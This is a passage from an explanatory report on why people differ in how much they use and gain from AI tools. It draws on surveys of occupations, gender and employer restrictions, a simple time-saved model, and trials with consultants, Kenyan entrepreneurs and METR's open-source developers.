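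The ratings are hard to validate because human raters often disagreed about the same dialogue. The ratings are also based on the prompts themselves, so a high rating may only mean that the prompt was well written, whatever its author was thinking. The researchers accept they have not shown that thinking about the AI's knowledge causes better results.

The experiment also didn't test whether practice improves the skill. Riedl and Weidmann doubt that experience with chatbots explains the ratings, because the same person's prompts varied from one question to the next and the better ones got better replies. But practice could still improve the skill, just as it improves a tennis player's serve, which also varies from point to point. The skill could equally be a lasting trait, which would fit the finding that Copilot's heavy users were different from the beginning.

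Better models make the skill harder to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper from the Straits Institute for Applied AI, argues that designers of tests of skill with AI must first find out how well the AI does on each item alone. If the AI gets an item right 95% of the time, someone who just pastes in the question will score about 95%, and the item will reveal almost nothing about that person. The logic is sound, though the institute has an interest in the argument because it is developing a commercial test of this kind.

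GPT-4o alone answered 71% of Riedl and Weidmann's questions correctly, and current models would probably answer many more. Riedl and Weidmann expect skill with AI to become more valuable as AI improves, because in their data skill helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. This pattern can't continue once the AI is always right and the user only has to copy the answer, but it may still hold for longer jobs, where someone has to guide the work and decide whether to accept it.

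In the institute's simulations, a current model could complete alone many tasks that test designers would normally consider hard. The person's remaining work included noticing information that arrived later, knowing whose decision something was, and finishing the work for its recipient. People probably learn much of this by doing a job, and months of practice with a chatbot may add little.

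## The view that the gap comes from jobs, employers and need

People can be light users of AI without lacking any skill. A truck driver has few tasks that a chatbot can do, a financial adviser's employer may forbid using one, and someone who writes one difficult letter a month may need one only for that letter. If such circumstances explain the gap, it would remain among people who knew their subjects equally well and had practised with AI for equally long.

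This argument is mainly about how much people use AI and what they use it for. It is less useful for explaining why two people get different results when they use AI for the same task. Researchers can't test the argument with chat logs, which leave out people who never use the tool, so most of the evidence comes from surveys.

### Jobs with few suitable tasks

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses four rounds of a national US survey from August 2025 to May 2026, each with about 5,000 people. Workers saw the ten most important tasks that O*NET lists for their occupation and reported which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

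AI use varied widely between occupations. About 81% of computer programmers used AI at work, compared with 14% of janitors and 5% of animal caretakers. Among people who read documents to gather technical information, 61% used AI to help. Nobody in the survey used it to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos, found that 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

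But some people whose jobs seem well suited to AI rarely use it. Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's use from ratings of how many of its tasks AI could greatly speed up. The ratings accounted for about half of the differences between occupations, and some predictions were far off:

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Network administrators | 57% | 82% |
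| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Receptionists | 54% | 8% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers face compliance and data confidentiality rules, fixed routines and weak incentives, and may also have limited technical skills. Chief executives can largely decide how they work. The survey did not test these explanations, and the estimate for a single occupation can be based on as few as 20 people.

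### What employers allow and encourage

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, asked Danish workers what held them back from using ChatGPT. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they surveyed 18,000 people in 11 occupations with tasks that ChatGPT could speed up, including teachers, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to government records of the workers' careers and earnings. Overall, 41% had used ChatGPT for work, but the share ranged from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers.

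Within an occupation, younger and less experienced workers were more likely to have used ChatGPT. With other characteristics held fixed, the likelihood fell by 0.7 percentage points with each extra year of age and by 0.6 with each extra year of experience. Users had nevertheless earned slightly more than their colleagues before ChatGPT existed, which Humlum and Vestergaard interpret as a sign that more able workers adopted it first.

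When workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% intended to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Of those who didn't intend to, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% were afraid of losing their job to the technology or becoming dependent on it. Restrictions were more of an obstacle in occupations that handle sensitive information, such as finance and law.

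In an experiment within the survey, Humlum and Vestergaard told a randomly chosen group of respondents how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on the respondents' tasks. This changed the group's beliefs for at least two weeks, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did. Ignorance of the benefits therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The researchers think restrictions and the need for training explain the result, though they note that giving people information often fails to change behaviour.

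Employer restrictions fit well with the view that circumstances explain the gap. The need for training fits less well because, although employers can provide training, workers who ask for it are saying that they lack a skill. Some may also be reluctant to try the tool, since people who had already used ChatGPT were less likely to say they needed training.

These answers describe ChatGPT's first year. Humlum, quoted in PsyPost's *New research reveals staggering gender gap in ChatGPT adoption*, says the inequalities could narrow or widen as more people adopt AI and firms reorganise their work. More employers have since introduced AI, at least in the US. In August 2025, 37% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had introduced AI to improve its work. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 47%, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

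People who use AI at work also tend to have better jobs. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), conducted with Jobs for the Future and other partners, surveyed more than 17,000 US workers. It classes 41% of them as having "quality jobs", based on pay and benefits, safety and respect, chances to develop, influence over decisions, and control over how and when they work. Among employees who use AI at least weekly, 52% have such a job, compared with 32% of those who never use it. Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) reports that weekly users make up 28% of employees.

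In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, Jones (2026) reports that employees who use AI say it makes them faster and more creative. These employees are more likely to have already had a quality job, so the gains go disproportionately to people who already had an advantage at work.

The study doesn't show that using AI improves a job. Office jobs, for instance, often have both better conditions and more tasks that suit a chatbot. The definition of a quality job may also create part of the link, because it includes control over one's own work and influence over how an employer introduces technology. Both make it easier to use AI. More than 11,000 people took part in both 2025 and 2026, so researchers could check whether people who started using AI went on to move into better jobs.

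### People with no further use for the tool

Some people are free to use AI but don't often need it. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, made this argument in his February 2026 essay *How will OpenAI compete?*. OpenAI had described a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Evans suggests that OpenAI talks about this gap to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that meets a strong demand. Evans would blame the product rather than the user if someone opens a chatbot only once or twice a week and can't think of anything to ask it on an ordinary day.

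Many people fit this description. Most of the established ChatGPT users mentioned earlier had over a year to find out what it was for, and they typically still didn't need it daily.

Demand can be limited at work too. About 37% of the Danish workers, and 61% of teachers, said they would not do more of a task even if ChatGPT saved them time on it. For example, a teacher might be glad to finish marking 30 essays sooner but would have no reason to mark more.

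Light users also give reasons for hesitating that have little to do with skill. In an August 2026 survey for CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that people who used AI once a month or less most often worried about privacy or security (39%), ethics (37%) and accuracy (34%). Such worries can be sensible, as when a nurse keeps patients' details out of a chatbot. Only 5% of weekly users mentioned a steep learning curve, but people who found AI hard to learn may never have become weekly users.

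It is hard to tell whether someone has no need for AI or has a need they haven't noticed. Draxler, Buschek and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 US adults four months after ChatGPT's release for *Gender, Age, and Technology Education Influence the Adoption and Appropriation of LLMs*. Non-users gave both lack of need and lack of knowledge as reasons. Among users, those who rated themselves more expert were more likely to mention professional tasks such as formal writing and coding, while novices tended to test what the chatbot could do or use it for entertainment. The self-rated experts may have learned to use AI for work, or they may have had more work that suited it.

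### Gender gaps within the same occupation

Women were much less likely than men to use early chatbots. Draxler and colleagues found that 34% of women and 49% of men had used one. Differences in occupation could produce such a gap, but the Danish data show that most of it remains when women and men do the same work:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Gap in ever having used ChatGPT for work |
|---|---|
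| Occupation | 16 points |
| Occupation, age, experience, earnings and wealth | 14 points |
| All of these, plus workplace and mix of tasks | 12 points |

About three-quarters of the gap within occupations therefore remains among women and men who also share a workplace and do similar tasks. Women were about as optimistic as men about how much time ChatGPT could save, but less sure of their estimates. Adjusting for this uncertainty reduced the remaining gap only from 11.8 to 10.4 points.

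Among people who saw large time savings but did not plan to use ChatGPT, women more often cited a need for training as an obstacle (45% did), while men more often cited employers' restrictions and confidential data. Different rules for women and men therefore seem unlikely to explain the gap.

Knowledge of technology may matter more. Draxler and colleagues found that 66% of both women and men with a technology-related degree had used a chatbot, compared with 28% of women and 44% of men with other degrees. But the sample contained only about 70 women with technology degrees, and people who choose such degrees may already have been keener on new tools.

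More recent figures suggest that men still use AI more often than women. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 32% of women and 29% of men had not used AI at work in the previous week. Another 50% of women and 41% of men had used it on some days but not every day, which leaves about 18% of women and 30% of men as daily users. These figures appear to cover only people who use AI at work, so they don't measure whether women are still less likely to adopt it at all.

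Part of the difference may come from choice. In a survey by Jobs for the Future (2026), 31% of women and 44% of men were interested in becoming more familiar with AI tools and using them more. Among the women, 49% thought AI was doing more harm than good.

### Differences between people with the same job and access

People in the same job use AI very differently, which is the main objection to explaining the gap by circumstances. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In about four-fifths of occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six. Use was shallower still for individual tasks, with the share exceeding half in fewer than 3% of them.

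A worker's occupation accounted for less than 20% of the variation in who used AI, but AI use can still differ widely between occupations when the share is that small. Suppose half of all workers are in occupations where 70% use AI, and the other half are in occupations where 30% do. A worker in the first group is more than twice as likely to use AI, but occupation accounts for only 16% of the variation, because both groups contain many users and many non-users.

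Bick and colleagues also found that the task alone accounted for 11% of the variation in who used AI for each task, while the task and the individual together accounted for 44%. Some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for almost none. Age, sex, race and education explained little of this difference between people. The researchers suggest that experience, skills, beliefs and a willingness to experiment matter, but the survey didn't measure most of these directly.

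They also list the work environment as a possible cause, which weakens the objection. A worker whose employer bans AI probably won't use it for any of their tasks, and the analysis counts this as a difference between individuals.

Among survey respondents who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than the rest. Workers did 4.7 tasks on average. Early users may have been keener from the start, so Bick and colleagues also tested the effect of experience by comparing people according to how commonly other workers used AI for the rest of their tasks. They estimate that using AI for 10 percentage points more of one's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 points. Using AI at work also seemed to make people more likely to use it at home.

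These estimates assume that people who are keen on AI don't seek out work that suits it. If that is right, jobs and practice are partly compatible explanations, because a job with one obvious use for AI can lead someone to discover others. However, the tests measure how widely people use AI, not how good their results are.

Comparisons between people with the same access make it harder to attribute the gap to tasks alone. OpenAI found large gaps in use even among data analysts with company accounts, and the Danish gender gap persisted between colleagues with similar tasks. Broad differences in tasks between jobs can't explain these gaps, but they still explain why programmers use AI more than janitors do. A janitor who was skilled with AI would still not have a programmer's tasks.

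The same comparisons are weaker evidence against the role of employers. Two people with the same licence may have managers who encourage AI to different degrees. Comparing colleagues also can't show the effect of a company-wide ban, since the ban affects all of them. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare similar workers at firms with different rules, or follow a firm before and after it lifted a ban.

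Differences between colleagues are also weak evidence that light users are wrong about what they need. An analyst may send few messages because they lack skill with AI, or because they tried it and found that writing queries by hand was faster. The message count could be the same in either case.

The Danish survey provides a better test because it asked about tasks for which workers saw a benefit. Even among people who had used ChatGPT before and thought it could halve the time a task took, only 36% intended to use it for that task, and only 13% said they needed training before using it on the job. Some of these workers didn't expect to do the task in the next two weeks, but lack of a use for the tool can't explain most of the reluctance. Some had employers who restricted ChatGPT, so lack of skill isn't the only other explanation.

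## When beginners gain more than experts, and when they gain less

Knowing a subject has opposing effects on how much a person gains from AI. Experts work quickly without AI, so it has less time to save them. But they also explain the work better, get usable output more often and can check it faster. Which effect is larger depends on the task, so two findings that seem to conflict can both be right. New customer-support agents gained far more from an AI assistant than experienced agents did, but among Claude Code users, people who knew the subject reached verified success about twice as often as novices.

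### A simple model of time saved

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With AI, the user spends P minutes prompting and C minutes checking, and the output has a chance s of being usable. If it isn't usable, the user notices and does the whole task by hand. The average time with AI is then P + C + (1 − s)H, so the average saving is:

time saved = H − [P + C + (1 − s)H] = sH − P − C

AI therefore saves time on average only if s is greater than (P + C)/H.

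The invented examples below apply this to bounded and open tasks. A bounded task, such as fixing a formula so that a column adds up, comes with the materials needed and a clear standard for a good result. In an open task, such as working out why sales are falling, the user also has to decide what the problem is.

| Case | H (minutes) | s | P + C (minutes) | Minutes saved | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
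| Expert, ordinary task | 60 | 0.9 | 15 | 39 | 65% |
| Novice, open task | 120 | 0.6 | 35 | 37 | 31% |
| Novice, bounded task | 120 | 0.9 | 35 | 73 | 61% |
| Expert, familiar task | 20 | 0.7 | 15 | −1 | −5% |

Using AI makes the expert a minute slower on the familiar task, even though its output is usually right. Prompting and checking take 15 minutes, and the job takes 20 minutes without AI, so AI saves time only if its output is usable more than 75% of the time. On the ordinary task, the threshold is 25%.

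The novice saves twice as much time on the bounded task as on the open one, only because the output is usable more often. The real difference would probably be larger, since bounded tasks are also easier to check, and checking time is the same for both tasks in this example.

The ranking also depends on whether we measure the gain in minutes or as a percentage. The novice on the bounded task saves almost twice as many minutes as the expert on the ordinary task, but the expert saves a slightly larger percentage. If both are doing the same job, AI cuts the expert's time from 60 minutes to 21 and the novice's from 120 to 47. The gap between them shrinks from 60 minutes to 26, but the novice now takes 2.2 times as long as the expert instead of twice as long. Researchers could therefore use the same data to report that AI narrowed the gap or that it widened it.

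### When a novice misses an error

The model assumes that users catch every failure, but they are least likely to do so when they don't know the subject. On the open task, 40% of the novice's attempts fail. If the novice misses half of those failures and hands in the work anyway, one task in five contains an error. The novice also redoes fewer tasks by hand, so the recorded saving rises from 37 minutes to 61, and AI looks more useful to anyone who measures only time.

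The true saving depends on how long the errors take to fix later. If each one takes 120 minutes, the average saving falls back to 37 minutes. If each takes more than about five hours, the novice would have done better without AI. A wrong figure in an internal draft might take a few minutes to fix, but in a signed contract it could cost far more than the task was worth.

### Consultants on two kinds of task

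Skilled people also miss AI's errors. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The paper calls the limit of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because AI can do some tasks but fail at others that seem equally hard to people. The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so it shows where the frontier was then.

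Every consultant first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half the consultants (385) worked on tasks that GPT-4 handled well. They had to develop a shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from proposing ideas to drafting a press release.

On average, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the introduction. Consultants in both the top and bottom halves on the earlier task improved, and those in the bottom half improved more. This fits the view that beginners gain more, although everyone in the sample was a highly educated professional. The comparison by skill also measures AI users against their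 own earlier scores, so some of the bottom half's catching up may be chance.

The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the material.

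| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Time per correct recommendation | Persuasiveness and coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 45 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 44 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and introduction | 60% | 26 minutes | 44 minutes | 7.3 |

This closely matches the case of the missed error. The consultants with AI finished sooner, but they spent almost as much time per correct answer as those without it. Even that comparison overstates the benefit of AI, because it counts a wrong recommendation only as wasted time, when a client might act on it.

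AI also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who did not know which brand was correct rated AI users' arguments more highly than those of people without AI, even when both had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged only the memo would probably have preferred the work of the less accurate group. The introduction to prompting may have reduced accuracy, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

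Consultants who had spent less time at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to find the right brand. That figure combines consultants who used AI with those who didn't, so it doesn't show that AI misled junior consultants more than senior ones. The brand question was also a single task designed to defeat GPT-4, so it doesn't show how often consultants would meet such a problem in their normal work. Newer models can do more, and may now be able to answer the brand question correctly. But they can still mislead users when they give a plausible wrong answer that the user has no obvious reason to doubt.

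### Business advice in Kenya

Running a business is more open-ended than either of the consultants' tasks, since nobody sets the question. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice with 640 small business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. They randomly assigned 322 owners to receive an adviser built on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp. The other 318 received business training guides. The researchers surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profit three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards.

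On average, the adviser had no statistically significant effect. But Otis and colleagues found that it reduced performance by nearly 10% among businesses that had been below the median, and may have raised it by more than 15% among those above. The evidence is stronger for harm than for benefit. After the researchers corrected for testing several results at once, the p-value was 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

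The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Each question brought three to five suggestions, and the average owner received nearly two dozen in total, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*. The groups differed in which suggestions they followed. The trial's researchers explain in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that weaker owners more often cut prices or spent more on advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners more often chose changes that suited their business. For example, an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

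In the model, a suggestion is usable if it suits the particular business, and checking means working out which suggestions do. An owner can check a corrected spreadsheet in minutes, but may need weeks of sales figures to discover that a discount was a mistake. Good judgement before acting therefore matters much more in running a business than in customer support.

That explanation is less certain than the difference in results, because the researchers could not randomise which advice owners followed. In an early version of the paper, from February 2024, Otis and colleagues instead attributed the weaker owners' results to their asking for help with harder problems. A business may also struggle because of a bad location or too little cash rather than its owner's poor judgement, and a price cut that a strong business can survive may hurt a weak one.

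The adviser's effect did not differ detectably between people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and everyone else (p = 0.52). However, it is unclear how much practice with AI the participants had. According to the paper's appendix, 36% were weekly ChatGPT users, but according to the article, 80% had never used a generative AI tool.

### Experienced developers on familiar code

The best-known case of experts losing time comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed jobs their projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and completed 246 of them, taking about two hours on each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI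 for each job. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

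The developers' misjudgement helps explain why they lost time. They were free to ignore AI whenever they expected it to slow them down, so developers who could predict this accurately would have lost little or no time. They seem to have kept using it because they thought it was helping.

The developers' situation resembles the model's case of an expert doing a familiar task. They knew the code well, so they could do the work quickly by hand. AI struggled with the projects, which averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Among them, 75% said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer explained that the AI lacked the information that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case in older data.

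These figures don't fit directly into the formula, though. The acceptance rate can't serve as s, because a developer may reject several suggestions before getting one that works. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it, so neither activity can explain the whole slowdown.

In the trial, AI slowed developers more on kinds of jobs they already knew well, which supports the idea that familiarity matters. On unfamiliar jobs, they often found AI helpful. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code) for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on familiarity moderate because it depends on small subsets of the jobs and partly on developers' impressions, which were wrong about AI's overall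 effect.

All 16 participants were experts on their projects, so the trial doesn't show that novices would have gained. It also provides little evidence that the developers just needed more practice with the tool. Those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and the researchers found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though they don't rule out that much longer experience would help.

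### Why the 2026 follow-up is hard to interpret

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, but more developers now refused to work without them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Margin of error |
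|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates suggest a benefit, but both later ones are compatible with no effect. They also leave out many of the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

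Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer leaves three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the measurement, the measured saving on the remaining seven is only 14%.

METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the measured effect is probably a lower bound. It believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more.

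The follow-up therefore can't establish whether experts now gain more than novices. But it shows that the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to how current tools affect developers' speed, and that the developers who depend most on AI are the hardest to study.

One way to avoid refusals is to give everyone AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This design doesn't compare AI with no AI, but researchers could use it to compare experts with novices by giving both groups the same task and models.

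### What decides who gains

Whether a task is bounded or open probably matters most. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made course materials, points out that in trials where weaker workers gained most, the AI either supplied expertise they lacked or did tasks on which its output was reliably good. In trials where AI widened gaps or did harm, users had to decide what to accept. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT helped most with a complex but unambiguous reading task, while differences between people grew slightly on a more ambiguous one.

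Experts don't necessarily gain more on every open task. In the worked examples, the novice saves nearly as many minutes on the open task as the expert does on the ordinary one. The expert's advantage grows if the novice gets usable output less often or acts on bad output.

It also matters whether people choose when to use AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial of GitHub Copilot in which all the programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot were 56% faster, according to the figure Becker and colleagues cite. METR's developers chose their own jobs, but a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. In everyday work, people can save AI for the jobs it does well.

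Their gains on those jobs can look very large. METR (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that the tool made the work between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The figures are rough because a language model estimated how long the tasks would have taken by hand. They also cover only work that the staff had chosen to give to Claude Code. An expert who chooses such tasks well may benefit from AI overall even if it would slow down most of their work.

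Checking is easiest when something other than the user's own knowledge can reveal a mistake. The programmers building a web server had automatic tests that showed whether it worked, while the consultants choosing a brand had nothing similar. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a study of 20 professionals analysing data, found that experts more often reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often checked it only superficially. Novices may therefore spend less time checking than experts, but only because they check poorly. In that study, however, the approaches that preserved people's understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

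The model also leaves out output that is only partly usable. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, workers used 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor changes, and revised the rest more heavily. How much they edited was not consistently related to how much time they said they saved. Heavily editing a draft can still be quicker than starting from nothing, and a polished draft may take a long time to verify.

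Finally, saving time with AI does not always add as much value. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. AI can change which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but if the dashboard barely helps the project, most of the nine hours saved should not count as a gain. The survey answers are also self-reports, which METR's first trial showed can be very wrong.

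The gains people make with AI may not last when they work without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. But on a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain.

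## Whether heavier use produces more work

People who save time on single tasks don't necessarily get more done over a week. They also have to spend the saved time on something useful, and their employer has to need the extra work. There is plenty of evidence that heavy users save more time, though most of it is self-reported. There is less evidence that they produce more, and very little that their employers earn more as a result.

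### How unevenly the saved hours fall

The largest recent survey on time saved is Northeastern University's *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which covered 38,375 US adults between June and August 2026, of whom 20,275 were working. Its AI users are the 45% of workers who use AI for their job at least once a month. Nearly three-quarters of these users, or a third of all workers, say AI saves them at least an hour a week.

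The 9% of workers who save eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved. When the researchers valued each hour by household income, the 10% of workers with the most valuable savings accounted for 68% of the total value. Household income is a rough measure of what an hour of work is worth, since it can include a partner's earnings.

| Group of workers | Share who say AI saves them at least an hour a week |
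|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High school graduates | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Banking and finance | 54% |
| Professional services | 50% |
| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality and service | 20% |
| Men | 38% |
| Women | 27% |

In the remaining industries, the share ranged from 22% to 37%. Time savings also rose steeply with seniority. Workers aged 25 to 44 were more likely to save time (39%) than those aged 45 to 64 (28%) or 18 to 24 (25%).

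Most of the education gap in time saved comes from whether people use AI at all. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% use it at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. About 80% of the users with graduate degrees save at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of the high school graduates who use it. If high school graduates used AI as widely as people with graduate degrees, and 67% of users still saved that much time, the share of all high school graduates saving at least an hour a week would rise from 20% to 49%. That would close about three-quarters of the gap, though this is probably an overestimate because many nonusers have jobs with few suitable tasks.

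These figures depend on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and METR's developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The sample also came from an online survey marketplace rather than a random draw from the population. The researchers set quotas for age, gender and race, and weighted the answers to match the US population. But people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than others of the same age and education, and weighting can't correct for that.

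A government survey suggests that the highest savings may be overstated. The U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, 31% said one to two, 15% said three to four, and another 15% said more than four. So at most 15% reported saving eight hours, compared with about 20% of users in the Northeastern survey. The Northeastern share should have been lower, because that survey's users include people who open an AI tool only once a month.

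### Whether more use saves more time

For its 2025 enterprise report, OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies and compared the time they said AI saved them with records of their use. On average, they said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it. People in data science, engineering and communications reported 60 to 80 minutes.

Heavier users reported saving more time. Workers who said they saved more than 10 hours a week used eight times as many credits as those who said they saved none. Credits are OpenAI's units of use, and advanced features such as Codex consume more of them. People who used ChatGPT for about seven kinds of task also reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for about four.

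OpenAI concludes that the benefits grow directly with depth of use, but the survey compares different people at one time. An analyst whose job includes seven tasks that suit a chatbot will use it more and save more than a colleague with four. People enthusiastic about AI may also use it more and give higher estimates of what it saves them.

National surveys have used the same questions for almost two years, so they allow a rough check. The first three rows below come from the FRED Blog, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other two are derived from them.

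| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Hours saved, as a share of all work hours | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Minutes saved per hour of use | 23 | 21 |
| Hours saved per user in a 40-hour week | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Total savings grew by more than a third, but only because more people used AI. The average user spent slightly more of the week with AI and saved about as much time as before, even though the models had improved greatly. These are again self-reports, and the last row assumes users work the same hours as everyone else. Later adopters may also have had fewer suitable tasks, which would hide larger savings among people who had used AI from the start. Even so, the figures don't show the average user saving more per hour as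 AI use spreads.

The savings also depend on the activity. In a Gallup survey reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users said they had spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, but most reported no change in how much they collaborated or in the mental effort their work took. Someone whose day consists mostly of meetings therefore has less to gain from heavier use than someone who writes reports.

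Checking and correcting AI output uses up some of the time AI saves. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 people who work with digital tools in the US, the UK and Australia. They said AI saved them 11 hours a week, but according to the Miami Herald, they also spent more than six hours a week "botsitting", which means checking AI output, fixing its mistakes and rerunning prompts.

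If the workers had not already subtracted those six hours, their net saving was under five hours. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that most people don't realise how much time they put into the tools to get the savings they report, which suggests the workers had not subtracted it. The AI company Glean sponsors the institute that published the study, though several of the study's authors are university researchers.

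### How the choice of task affects the saving

Two people who use AI for the same number of hours can save very different amounts of time if they delegate different tasks. For its January 2026 index, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person with and without AI. The estimated speed-up was 9 times for requests that take 12 years of schooling to understand, and 12 times for those that take 16 years, roughly a college degree. Claude succeeded on 66% of tasks that needed a degree, slightly less than the 70% for tasks that needed less than a high school education.

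These differences nearly cancel out if users redo every failed task by hand. At a 9-fold speed-up and 70% success, the attempt with AI takes 1/9 of the original time and redoing failures adds an average of 30%, for a total of 41%. At a 12-fold speed-up and 66% success, the total is 42%. AI therefore saves close to 60% of the time in both cases.

But harder tasks usually take longer, so the same percentage reduction saves more minutes. If a simpler task takes one hour without AI and a harder one takes three, AI would save an average of 35 minutes on the first and 104 on the second. The second figure should be somewhat lower, because Claude succeeds less often on longer tasks. AI would still save more minutes on the three-hour task unless the success rate fell below about 28%.

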